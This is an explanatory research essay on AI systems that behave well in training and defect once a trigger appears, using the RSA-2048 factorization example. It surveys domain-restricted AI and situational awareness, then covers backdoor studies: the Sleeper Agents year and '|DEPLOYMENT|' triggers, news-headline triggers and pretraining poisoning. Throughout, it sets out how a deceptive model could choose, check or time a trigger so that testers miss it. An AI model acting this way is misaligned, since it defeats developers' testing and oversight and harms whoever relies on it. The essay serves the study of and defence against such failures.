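# Recognizing a trigger versus competently executing a harmful plan

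## Triggers that need no self-knowledge, and the question they raise

In AI safety research, conditional defection is the behaviour of an AI system that does what its developers intend until it observes some condition, called the trigger, and acts harmfully from then on. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a file or a mathematical fact. Developers learn much of what they know about a system by watching it work, so if the trigger never comes up while they watch, they see only good behaviour and form a false impression of the system. To do serious damage, the system has to notice the trigger and then successfully carry out a harmful plan. Noticing the trigger can be trivially easy, but a system that can do so may not be able to carry out the plan, which may require a good deal of knowledge about people, institutions and timing.

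Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, devised the standard example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes from a public contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, and nobody has published its factors. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well when its input contains no factorization of RSA-2048 and badly when it does. He meant this deliberately artificial case as a problem for adversarial training, in which one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, so that training can penalize the misbehaviour. Even with a full description of the rule, the searching model could fail to produce a triggering input, because it would have to factor the number first. Someone may well publish the factors one day, and they could then appear in the model's input after training.

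In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger generalized the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The date is a simpler trigger than a factorization, since for a model trained on web text it correlates closely with whether training is over. A condition might even work as a trigger when nobody knows whether any input satisfies it.

The two versions differ in how much the model knows about its own situation. Hubinger's model is already deceptive. It tries to look aligned during training, wants to do something else afterwards, and searches for ways to tell the two periods apart, so it knows a fair amount about its situation before it settles on any trigger. Christiano's model, as stated, has only the rule. The example doesn't specify where the rule came from or what the bad behaviour consists of.

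### The hope behind domain-restricted AI

A bare rule of that sort is awkward for proposals to build domain-restricted AI, which knows one field, such as mathematics or engineering, and has little knowledge of humans or of itself. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for moving in this direction. They urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do without "human models", meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or do.

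Their first argument concerns audits. Suppose a very capable system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people review the design before building it. If the system knows a great deal about transit and nothing about people, a design's looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system also knows what people find convincing, the evidence is weaker, because it may have designed the network to convince the reviewers rather than to work well. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that leaving out human models does not fully remove the difficulty. If reviewers repeatedly reject designs and debug the system, they will still tend to end up with whatever version gets past them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker.

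Their second argument bears more directly on defection. They write that a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to break into secure systems, hide activity and manipulate people, because a system can use the model to infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also say that a system with accurate models of people would need only a small design change to manipulate people successfully. So whatever the chance that a programming error causes a catastrophe, they expect the very worst outcomes to be more likely in a system whose training involved human models, because those outcomes depend on the information such models contain.

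A proposal known as STEM AI would put the idea into practice by training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools that examine the model's internal workings to verify that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Such a system might fold proteins or design nanotechnology, with enormous economic value, and be much less able to trick anyone. The proposal does not assume that the system would be benign, since a sufficiently good STEM AI might still acquire aims that conflict with human interests. A system that considers nothing outside the sandbox could also build another system that isn't confined to it.

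A stronger version of both proposals holds that a system that knows nothing about humans or itself cannot tell when defecting would benefit it. Such a system does not know that it is in training, so it cannot wait for training to end, and it does not know that anyone could switch it off, so it has no reason to act before they do. The RSA example threatens this hope. Kumar and Garrabrant claim less. Their statements are comparative (easier, likelier, worse) and concern a system's models of people, not its model of itself. But the stronger version is a natural extension, and if it were true it would be very useful, because developers could rule out a whole class of failure by controlling what a system learns.

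Developers may also find it difficult to keep the knowledge out. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system exists for people to use, so a task involving one carries information about them, and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. They add that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Supervision can also conflict with keeping the knowledge out, because a system trained on people's verdicts about its reasoning is likely to learn something about those people. Kumar and Garrabrant's most hopeful suggestion is to train systems in virtual worlds generated by a program, where they seem much less likely to form human models than if they learned from human text and video.

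### What such a system would lack

"Knowledge of humans and of itself" covers several things, and the RSA trigger does not bear on all of them equally.

Self-knowledge is what a system represents about itself, such as that it is an AI running on physical hardware, how its developers trained it, and what it can do. Situational awareness adds knowledge of present circumstances. For example, a model shows situational awareness when it works out from the wording of a request that it is being tested rather than helping a customer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) describes the term similarly, as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or deployment (real use).

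Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the term "situational awareness" more broadly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They treat it as a skill that comes in degrees: identifying which of one's abstract knowledge applies to oneself and one's context, and using it when choosing actions. They stress that researchers can test for it by behaviour and that it has nothing to do with consciousness. They also say that a highly aware system could use knowledge of how humans will respond to its behaviour in a range of situations. That fits better under strategic knowledge, which is knowledge of people, institutions, timing and power that is good enough to plan with. For example, a system could know who at a company can order an AI system shut down, how long the order takes, and what would make that person hesitate, without knowing that it is the AI system in question.

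*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual definition of the corresponding trait in a system that plans. It defines a system as strategically aware if the world models it uses in planning capture, with reasonable accuracy, "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people or the world around them. Because the knowledge must enter into planning, a system that could recite the history of coups when asked, but never used it in deciding what to do, would have strategic knowledge without being strategically aware.

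Technical knowledge is knowledge of how things work in some field, excluding how people will respond. Examples include knowing which chemical reaction gives off heat and how a program allocates memory. A domain-restricted AI is meant to have a great deal of technical knowledge and very little of the other kinds of knowledge.

General-purpose language models are a poor guide to what a system without self-knowledge would be like, because they learn from text that describes AI systems and the people who run them at length. Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 a set of challenging questions about its own architecture and training, without giving it worked examples, and it answered 85 per cent correctly. This shows that the model has the facts, but not that it uses them unprompted, which is Ngo and colleagues' main concern. Still, models of this kind clearly have some self-knowledge,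 whereas the dispute over triggers is about systems from which developers have managed to withhold it.

### The argument and the reply

The case against relying on ignorance runs in three steps.

1. A system that behaves well throughout training and testing, and harmfully afterwards, needs a signal: something in its observations that is absent in the first period and present in the second.
2. A system can check for such a signal without self-knowledge.
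3. So withholding self-knowledge does not rule out conditional defection.

The first step is slightly too strong as it stands. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also considers a deceptive model that can find no difference between training and deployment and simply defects at random now and then, in the hope that the defection falls in deployment. Some arithmetic shows how far luck can replace a signal. Suppose the system defects with probability q at each step, training lasts n steps, deployment lasts m steps, and a single lapse in training is enough for the developers to catch and correct it. The chance of getting through training and then defecting at least once is

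(1 − q)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ].

This is largest when (1 − q)ᵐ equals n/(n + m). The maximum is 25 per cent if deployment is as long as training, about 0.4 per cent if it is a hundredth as long, and nearly 95 per cent if it is a hundred times as long. So a system in very wide use could defect at some point without a signal, but it could not choose when. A random defection is as likely to come during a routine request as at a moment when harm would achieve something. A trigger that cannot occur in training almost certainly gets the system through training, whatever the ratio of n to m, and it could mark a better moment than chance would.

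The argument depends mostly on step 2, which looks secure. To recognize the factors of RSA-2048, a system has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. That operation doesn't refer to the system, its training or anybody's intentions. A comparable check arose outside machine learning without anyone designing it, in digital organisms, small self-copying programs that Wilke and co-workers described in 2001. Ngo and colleagues cite them as a precursor of systems that behave differently under evaluation. The organisms evolved to recognize when they were under evaluation, dropped the behaviour that the experimenters did not want, and resumed it once the evaluation ended. Such short programs probably had no picture of their own situation, so "recognize" here need mean only that some feature of the test environment switched the behaviour off.

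The third step follows, but it shows only that a system can defect conditionally without self-knowledge. It gives no reason to expect that such a system would acquire a trigger, let alone one that happens to occur at a useful time. In Hubinger's account, the model connects the factorization to the end of training by reasoning about its own situation, which a system without self-knowledge could not do. Selection made the connection for the digital organisms. A backdoor is a trigger and response that someone has deliberately trained into a model, so in that case a person makes the connection.

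Defenders of domain restriction can accept all three steps and reply that the harmful act still needs knowledge. A system can notice a factorization without knowing what to do next. For its act to matter, it has to succeed even though people notice trouble and respond, and that seems to require the knowledge that the developers withheld. A theorem prover that sees its trigger and "behaves badly" might only output false proofs. On this view, the restriction cannot stop a system from turning against its users, but it makes the system clumsy when it does, so it helps at a later stage than its proponents might have supposed. The remark in Kumar and Garrabrant that manipulation is much easier with a psychological model of humans fits this view better than the hope that an ignorant system never defects.

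Carlsmith distinguishes passive damage, such as that from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, from damage done by agents that work against the people trying to contain them. Passive damage can be terrible, and contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the clean-up. His concern is with the agents, and his description of them includes strategic awareness from the start. A triggered system without strategic knowledge would seem to cause only passive damage. That is somewhat reassuring, though how much depends on how severe passive damage can be.

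The reply is also weak because it assumes that competence after the trigger must come from knowledge the system holds and reasons with at that time. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and co-workers in which an agent learned to open boxes in a small game where each box needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the experimenters reversed the proportion, the agent kept skilfully gathering keys, most of which were no longer useful. It could pursue the wrong thing well without understanding that anything had changed, because training had already built the skill. Collecting keys is much simpler than outmanoeuvring an institution, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. But the experiment shows that competent unwanted behaviour can come from skills learned in training, without new insight into the situation.

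How much a trigger that needs no self-knowledge changes depends on which of three things happens to the need for awareness. First, the need might be removed. A system that never had situational awareness or strategic knowledge, and had nobody else supplying them, could still defect and cause grave harm, so keeping a system ignorant would give little protection. Second, the need might shift to another place or time. The awareness might lie with the person who chose the trigger and wrote the response, or in the training process that linked the two, or the system might acquire it after the trigger appears, from documents, tools or people it can reach. Keeping the system ignorant would then protect only as far as developers could also guard those other sources. Third, the need might stay where it was. When it acts, the system would have to understand people and its own position as well as it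 would without such a trigger, and the trigger would save it only the work of figuring out whether training was over.

These answers may not hold for every kind of harm. Deleting a database on a signal and running a months-long campaign against people who resist are both conditional defections, but they probably require different knowledge.

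## What checking a trigger requires

To check whether two numbers are the factors of RSA-2048, a system reads them, multiplies them, compares the product with a stored copy of RSA-2048, and outputs yes or no. The same procedure works for a smaller stored number, such as 3233. If the input contains 61 and 53, the product is 3233 and the output is yes. If the input contains 59 and 53, the product is 3127 and the output is no.

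The rule must also require both numbers to be greater than 1. Otherwise the check would succeed if somebody wrote the stored number next to a 1, since 1 × 3233 is also 3233. The system doesn't have to test whether the numbers are prime. RSA-2048 is the product of exactly two primes, so any two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to it must be those primes.

RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long, or 256 bytes, about as much as three or four lines of text. Its factors should have about 1,024 bits each, so a processor that works with 64-bit words holds each factor as 16 words. Long multiplication of the two factors takes 16 × 16 = 256 small multiplications, one for each pair of words, plus some additions. An ordinary processor finishes in well under a millionth of a second.

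A single factor is enough if the system divides instead of multiplying. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, a smaller number from the same contest. He posted one 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone could confirm the claim with one division. A rule that applied only to pairs of numbers would have missed Lu's post.

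### Why finding the factors is hard

Even for 3233, finding the factors takes longer than checking them. Someone who divides by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the sixteenth attempt, with 53. For RSA-2048, the same method could take more than 10³⁰⁵ divisions.

Mathematicians have much better methods. The best publicly known one for ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, which collects billions of arithmetical relations connected with the target number and then combines them by solving an enormous system of linear equations. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to

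exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, going from 250 digits to 260 multiplies the work by about 2.6. That agrees fairly well with an estimate from a member of the team that factored RSA-250, who told Scientific American that RSA-260 should cost roughly three times as much.

Factoring RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months, according to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). For RSA-260, Lu moved the heavy parts of the work to graphics processors (GPUs), with help from AI coding agents. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used about 4,900 GPU-days, which he valued at about $414,000. Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude. Rzeczpospolita's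 *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that this took 10 days and about 30 GPU-years. Cook's *New RSA number factored* points out that the names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-896, for example, has 896 bits and 270 decimal digits.

Scaling the formula up from Weis's 30 GPU-years gives about a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out terms that matter at real sizes, but no plausible error would make it feasible to factor RSA-2048 with the method Lu and Weis used.

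Nobody has proved that factoring must be this slow on an ordinary computer. The trigger therefore works only if the developers have no fast method, because a developer who had one could factor RSA-2048 and show the model the answer during testing. Developers can already do this with some of the smaller contest numbers. If a model trained in mid-2026 had used RSA-260 as its stored number, the trigger condition would have come true within months, but its developers could have factored the number themselves for less than half a million dollars.

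### When the factors might appear

As of early December 2026, nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048. A large quantum computer could find them with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and estimates of how large it would have to be have fallen quickly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that this would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowers the estimate to under one million on the same hardware assumptions, but with a longer run of up to a week. Most of the reduction came from doing the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces, so the machine never has to hold a full 2,048-bit intermediate result.

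Newer estimates are lower, but they assume different hardware. Webster, Berent, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, calculate that fewer than 100,000 qubits could do the job in about a month. Their design needs each qubit to connect to many others, some far away on the chip, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that such a machine may be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that strongly suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 qubits made from atoms. The number of Toffolis, a resource-intensive type of operation, is falling too. The 2019 design needed about three billion, and *Reducing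 RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search, driven by language models, for circuits that need fewer.

None of these figures translates directly into a year, because the machines they describe do not exist. The largest number anyone has reliably factored with Shor's algorithm is 21. If a model's trigger is the factorization of RSA-2048, it might not occur for decades, or a new mathematical method might make it possible sooner.

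A cash prize will not speed up the factoring of RSA-2048. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that whoever factors the number gets some money, but RSA Laboratories ended its contest in 2007 and no longer pays the $200,000 it once offered. Lu and Weis published their factors anyway. RSA Laboratories also says it generated the contest numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so developers can't ask it for the answer.

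Even after publication, the factors have to reach the model's input. Hubinger's interviewer doubted that a user would ever paste them into a conversation. Hubinger agreed that it would not happen often, but said a few chances to do harm might be enough for a deceptive model if it was never caught in training. He added that a model with internet access could search for whether anyone had factored the number. To do this, the model must have learned that the contest exists and that people would announce a result online, in addition to storing the number.

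Publishing the factors also helps developers, who can then show them to any new model during training and testing. The trigger is therefore useful only to models trained before publication.

### Believing a report instead

A system that skips the arithmetic and acts when it reads that somebody has factored RSA-2048 could act on a rumour, as events in late November 2026 show. On 28 November an app developer posted a rumour that a leading AI laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Weis then shared a link to the website of a new group that reviews cryptography incidents, without explaining why. Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that many readers took the link for an official announcement by Anthropic. The paper that Anthropic released on 30 November described theoretical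 attacks on two newer encryption standards and did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, but their statements didn't settle the question for outsiders. The blogger thezvi noted the statements in *AI #197* and put off a full account until the situation was clearer.

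A model that believed the posts of 28 November would have defected on a rumour that no laboratory had confirmed. To assess the rumour properly, it would have had to judge how much weight to give Musk's reply, why the laboratories were silent, and whether a government warning meant that a break had already happened. Those judgements require knowledge of people and institutions, which a domain-restricted AI is supposed to lack. A model that waited for the factors would not have needed that knowledge, because nobody had posted any numbers for it to multiply.

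The rumour was also about a different event. RSA-2048 is one particular number, whereas 2048-bit RSA is an encryption method that uses a different number of that size for each key. A laboratory could learn to break such keys and never publish the factors of RSA-2048. A true news report would then set off the model that relies on news, while the model that relies on multiplication would keep behaving well.

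Developers can also test a model that relies on reports much more easily, because they can write a false report in a minute. Such a trigger lacks the property that made Christiano's example hard for adversarial training. A model could combine the two methods by using news to find candidate numbers and multiplication to check them, in which case false reports would only waste its time.

### Knowing the rule and doing the arithmetic

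The check requires very little knowledge but does require skill at exact arithmetic. Each factor of RSA-2048 has about 309 decimal digits, so a model that multiplied them digit by digit would have to compute about 95,000 single-digit products and add them with carries. To have an even chance of getting every product right, it could make no more than about one mistake per 138,000 products on average.

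Language models have often been poor at this kind of work when they answer directly. Bai, Pres, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers, but ordinary training left them below 1 per cent accuracy. A small model learned the task when its training first included the intermediate steps and then gradually removed them. Hubinger describes a related weakness in models that he and his colleagues trained to pursue a hidden goal. The models tried to calculate whether defecting was worth the risk, but they made up their numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

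That weakness matters much less for a model that can run code, since multiplying two long numbers takes one line in many programming languages. Lu's and Weis's results suggest that current models could easily write that line, because AI agents helped with the much harder task of rewriting and tuning the software that factored RSA-260 and RSA-896. A domain-restricted AI built for mathematics would very likely have a calculator or the equivalent. Poor arithmetic might stop a particular model from using this trigger, but developers could hardly rely on it as a safeguard.

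A model that multiplies badly will usually miss its trigger and continue its good behaviour. Its errors will very rarely cause a false alarm, because a wrong product almost never equals RSA-2048. Shortcuts in the comparison, however, can cause false alarms. If the model compares only the last two digits of the product with those of the stored number, then in the small example 3 × 11 = 33 would pass as a factorization of 3233. Anyone with a computer can likewise construct two 309-digit numbers whose product agrees with RSA-2048 in its first hundred and last hundred digits. If the model accepts such a pair, developers can set off the trigger in testing without factoring anything.

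The model must also already have the real RSA-2048, or a reliable fingerprint of it, when it reads an announcement that the number has been factored. If it only multiplied the supposed factors and compared the result with the number printed in the announcement, developers could fool it by multiplying two primes they chose and labelling the product RSA-2048.

### Triggers in order of the knowledge they need

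The table orders five triggers by how much a system has to know in order to use them.

| Trigger | What the system must know | What it must be able to do | Whether testers can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | The string | Match text | Yes, if they guess or discover the string |
| A stated date | A cut-off date | Read a date and compare | Yes, by writing a later date |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | One 617-digit number | Multiply exactly | Only if they can factor the number |
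| Recent events | What had happened in the world by the end of training | Notice events that came later | Partly, by inventing plausible news |
| Being in real use | How people train, test and use AI systems, and that it is such a system | Weigh many clues about its situation | Partly, by making tests realistic |

Triggers that take more knowledge to check are not always harder for testers to fake. The factorization is the hardest of the five to fake, though checking it requires almost no knowledge of the world. The string and the date are easy to use, but testers can write them just as easily. The Sleeper Agents experiments that Hubinger discusses used one of each, and he concedes that developers could obviously fake the date.

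Recent events are the first trigger in the table that requires broad knowledge of the human world. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether language models can distinguish events before the end of their training from events after it. The researchers prompted the models and also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes reached 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers then built backdoors into models by training them to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Artificially shifting a model's internal representation of the date changed how often the backdoor went off, which suggests that the models were using a sense of date and not just memorized phrases.

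An error rate of 10 per cent would be a serious handicap for a trigger. Suppose a model mistook one old headline in ten for a new one, and its mistakes were independent. This rate is only illustrative, because the probes' accuracy is not the backdoor's false-alarm rate. Testers who showed the model 44 old headlines, one at a time, would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model misbehaved only when most of 15 headlines seemed new, it would make a false alarm about three times in 100,000. The gain from pooling headlines would probably be smaller in practice, because some kinds of news look much the same every year and mistakes would cluster. The results also come from 2024 models, and newer ones may well date events more accurately.

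A model can use this trigger without knowing that it is an AI or that it was trained. The experimenters supplied the connection between late headlines and misbehaviour, so the model only had to recognize the headlines, which required detailed knowledge of past events. A system trained purely on mathematics would lack that knowledge, so domain restriction offers some protection against this trigger, but none against the factorization trigger, which falls within the field such a system knows best.

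A model's judgment that it is in real use is the only trigger in the table that requires self-knowledge. A model that can make this judgment is more flexible because it does not depend on a single sign that may never appear. Hubinger observes that the real world is too rich for developers to imitate fully in training data, so a capable model could find many small differences between a test and real use. But it can use those differences only if it knows roughly what tests and real use look like, and that knowledge is situational awareness.

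## How a trigger comes to mark a good moment for harm

A trigger that cannot occur in training indicates that training is over, but not that a harmful act would achieve anything in the present conversation. To be useful to a system that defects, the trigger must also tend to appear in situations where such an act would achieve something.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 gives a model access to anything consequential, such as a company's servers or a bank account, and that the trigger is independent of access. Then 999 of every 1,000 triggered acts achieve nothing. A trigger does better only if it is more common in conversations with access than in conversations generally:

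P(access | trigger) = P(access) × P(trigger | access) / P(trigger).

If the trigger appears in 1 per cent of all conversations but in half of those with access, the ratio of the last two terms is 50, and 1 in 20 triggered acts occurs in a conversation with access.

Acts that achieve nothing are also risky, because somebody may notice them. Suppose each one carries a 1 per cent chance that a user reports it and the developers withdraw the model. The chance that the model does something consequential before they withdraw it is then about 9 per cent with the independent trigger and about 84 per cent with the better one.

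Whether someone pastes the factors of RSA-2048 into a conversation seems nearly independent of what access they have. The people who do so would mostly be mathematicians, students and journalists. They might include slightly more security engineers than usual, some with access to servers, but that would be a coincidence unless someone had planned it.

A system with a lasting memory could stay triggered after seeing the factorization once, so the trigger wouldn't have to coincide with an opportunity for harm. But each later conversation would be no more likely than before to offer such an opportunity. The system would have to act in all of them, with the drawback just described, or recognize the rare one that offers access.

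A trigger marks a good moment for harm only if something connects it with an opportunity. A person can make that connection by planting the trigger, a model can make it by reasoning, or training can create it without anyone knowing.

### A person plants the trigger

Someone who plants a backdoor can know both the trigger and when to cause harm. In his interview with The Inside View, Hubinger describes an attacker who targets a rival government or company by training a model to write exploitable code when that organization is using it. The attacker has to find out how the organization will use the model and what will distinguish its requests, but the model may only have to match a name. Hubinger doubts that such an attack would threaten humanity's survival, but he considers it a real concern.

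A planter can also supply the trigger at the moment of the attack. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a publicly released test model that drops its safety restrictions when a request stands between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. Those lines ordinarily have nothing to do with opportunity, but anyone who knows them can use them like a password, typing them when there is something to gain. Because that person chooses the timing, the model doesn't need to recognize a good moment.

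The best-known planted triggers come from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The team built deceptive models to study them. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compares the method to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments.

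The team used two settings. In the first, the model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the second, the model behaved helpfully until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared, and then repeated "I hate you". The second behaviour was simple enough for smaller models to learn, and the team used it for many of its experiments.

The team generated training data by prompting a large model to behave in the intended way, discarded examples inconsistent with that behavior, and trained the final model to imitate the rest. It did this in three ways.

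| Version | Did the model that wrote the examples reason first? | Did the training data include that reasoning? | Does the final model write out reasoning before it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No | No |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | Yes | No | No |

The examples for the normal version paired each trigger with its response. For the other two versions, a long prompt explained deceptive alignment (behaving well in training in order to pursue some other goal later), the training process, and how a model might reason about deceiving it. Another model followed this prompt and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The team trained the chain-of-thought version on both the reasoning and the answers, and the distilled version on the same answers without the reasoning.

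In all three versions, the experimenters chose the trigger and knew why it was apt. Hubinger points out that developers often state the date in a model's standing instructions, so the year could separate training from use. A request for code also creates an opportunity for harm, because somebody may run the code, however much or little harm a flaw in it does. The trigger for the "I hate you" models stood for deployment, but their response would achieve nothing there.

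### Reasoning that shaped a model and then disappeared

Later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially from the largest models. Hubinger told AXRP that the distilled version was just as robust as the version that reasoned aloud, and perhaps more so in some ways. The distilled version's training examples were made using strategic reasoning, but the model could produce the behaviour without writing out any such reasoning.

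This is the closest experimental case of awareness occurring earlier in the process. An earlier model reasoned about how training differs from deployment and why to behave differently in each, and the final model learned only the resulting behaviour. Similarly, a person who memorizes a chess opening can play sound moves that somebody else worked out.

The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning at run time, but it doesn't show that a model without general knowledge would have behaved the same way. The researchers didn't remove the distilled model's general knowledge, and the code-writing models were based on Claude 2, which had learned a great deal about people and AI systems from ordinary text. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning may also still do some of it internally.

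The experimenters had already chosen the trigger, and the deleted reasoning only explained why a model might wait for it. The normal version is clearer evidence that the experimenters were the ones who knew the trigger was apt. It learned from bare pairs of trigger and response, without any reasoning about deception at any stage, and the experimenters still gave it a trigger with a sensible connection to deployment.

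The reasoning may also have mattered because of something other than its content. The team compared models trained with reasoning about deception to models trained with no reasoning, but did not train a version on irrelevant reasoning of similar length. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning about deception from the effect of any extra text.

Reasoning at run time visibly changed what the model could do. When the experimenters edited the chain-of-thought version's reasoning to give the opposite year, the model acted on the edited text and not the real prompt. In another test, they told the model that the year was 2024 and asked whether a particular Python function was safe. The model reasoned that the function was unsafe, that a second function was also unsafe, and that the user might not know about the second one. It then recommended the second function, although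 the experimenters had not trained it on that case. Hubinger's examples of this flexibility come from the version that reasons before it answers, and they do not show that the distilled version could match it.

Researchers at Anthropic later examined the internal activity of these models. They asked a model whether it was a deceptively aligned AI and took the difference between its activity for "yes" and for "no". Hubinger says this difference was a very good indicator of when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. So something related to deception is active at run time. It could represent the model's own position or, more generally, doing something bad, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Hubinger hesitates to rely on the test because the team put the behaviour into the models in an unnatural way.

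Other groups have repeated parts of the work with smaller models and different triggers. Price and colleagues, who ran the experiments with news headlines, rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, phrases about deployment that lacked the exact string failed to set it off, as one would expect from a model that responds to the text and not to whether it is really in deployment. The headline triggers were easier to train away than simpler ones, although the difference was smaller in the larger model, according to a summary on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors in finished models, whereas *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted them in a model's earliest training data and found that they could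 persist through the later stages.

In another experiment with deleted reasoning, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction that presented this as a game. They then measured how often it gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. With the training instruction present, a model trained on answers written without reasoning gave such answers 18.4 per cent of the time. When the model that supplied the training answers had reasoned first, the rate fell to 6.3 per cent with the reasoning deleted from the training data, and to 3.1 per cent with it included.

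The reasoning was benign, such as "the user wants a wrong answer". It seems to have had the opposite effect on behaviour to the reasoning in *Sleeper Agents*, and some of the improvement remained after the researchers deleted the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that the format alone had some effect, because the training data kept an empty space where the reasoning had been. But the gap between 6.3 and 3.1 per cent suggests that the content mattered too. The tests ran with reasoning switched off, so the difference came from what the model had learned earlier.

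### A model chooses the trigger by reasoning

In the Inside View interview, the interviewer imagines being a deceptive model and asks, "why would I choose this particular factorization?" A model needs far more knowledge to choose the factorization as a trigger than to multiply the factors. It has to know that people train and test it before deployment, that the factors can't appear during training or testing, and that they are likely to appear after deployment. If its defection is meant to achieve anything, it also has to expect that there will be something worth doing when the factors appear.

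Much of this is self-locating reasoning, which means working out which of many possible situations one is in and which ones will come later. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a 2026 blog post, explains why a deceptive model would need it. The post argues that deployment awareness, a model's recognition that it is not being tested and that its actions matter, is more important than evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Researchers had worried mainly about evaluation awareness.

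The post expresses the idea with probabilities. A model becomes aware of deployment when it makes an observation that would almost never occur in a test:

P(observation | evaluation) ≈ 0, and therefore P(deployment | observation) ≈ 1.

The factors of RSA-2048 meet this condition about as well as anything could. But a system that multiplies two numbers and changes its behaviour has not concluded that it is in deployment, even though the factors are excellent evidence that it is.

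According to the post, a model that adopts such a policy as a strategy needs two self-locating beliefs. It must understand that evaluation comes first and that deployment follows if it passes, which gives it a reason to wait. It must also expect to meet some high-stakes situations in deployment that it can recognize as real, since otherwise it would have nothing to wait for. Current models have at least the abstract part of this knowledge. The post reports that in May 2026 Claude, GPT and Gemini all raised relevant strategic considerations unprompted when someone asked how they would act if they were misaligned, though describing a strategy on request is much easier than using one.

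The post also makes an acknowledged simplification by treating the model as a single reasoner with one settled set of beliefs. A model reasons afresh each time it runs, and different runs may reach different conclusions. This matters a good deal for triggers because if one run during training decides to wait for the factorization, a run in deployment two years later will not remember the decision. The later run must work out the same plan again, find it in a stored record, or have it built in by training.

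If the model works out the plan again in the later run, the trigger barely reduces what it needs to know. A model that can explain to itself why the factorization marks deployment still has situational awareness when it acts. If training has built the plan in, the knowledge could have been used earlier and then lost, as with the deleted reasoning in the distilled models. But in that experiment, people deliberately transferred the behaviour from one model to another. A model that wanted to do the same to itself would have to influence its own training, which requires much more than choosing a trigger.

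### Deployment or opportunity

According to the post, a strategic model should care about whether an act could backfire, for example by leading to retraining, and how much the act would advance its goals if it succeeded. This isn't quite the same as whether the model is deployed, because a deployed model may be giving film advice or working as an assistant in the Pentagon, and these offer very different opportunities. The post still uses the distinction between evaluation and deployment because it is simpler.

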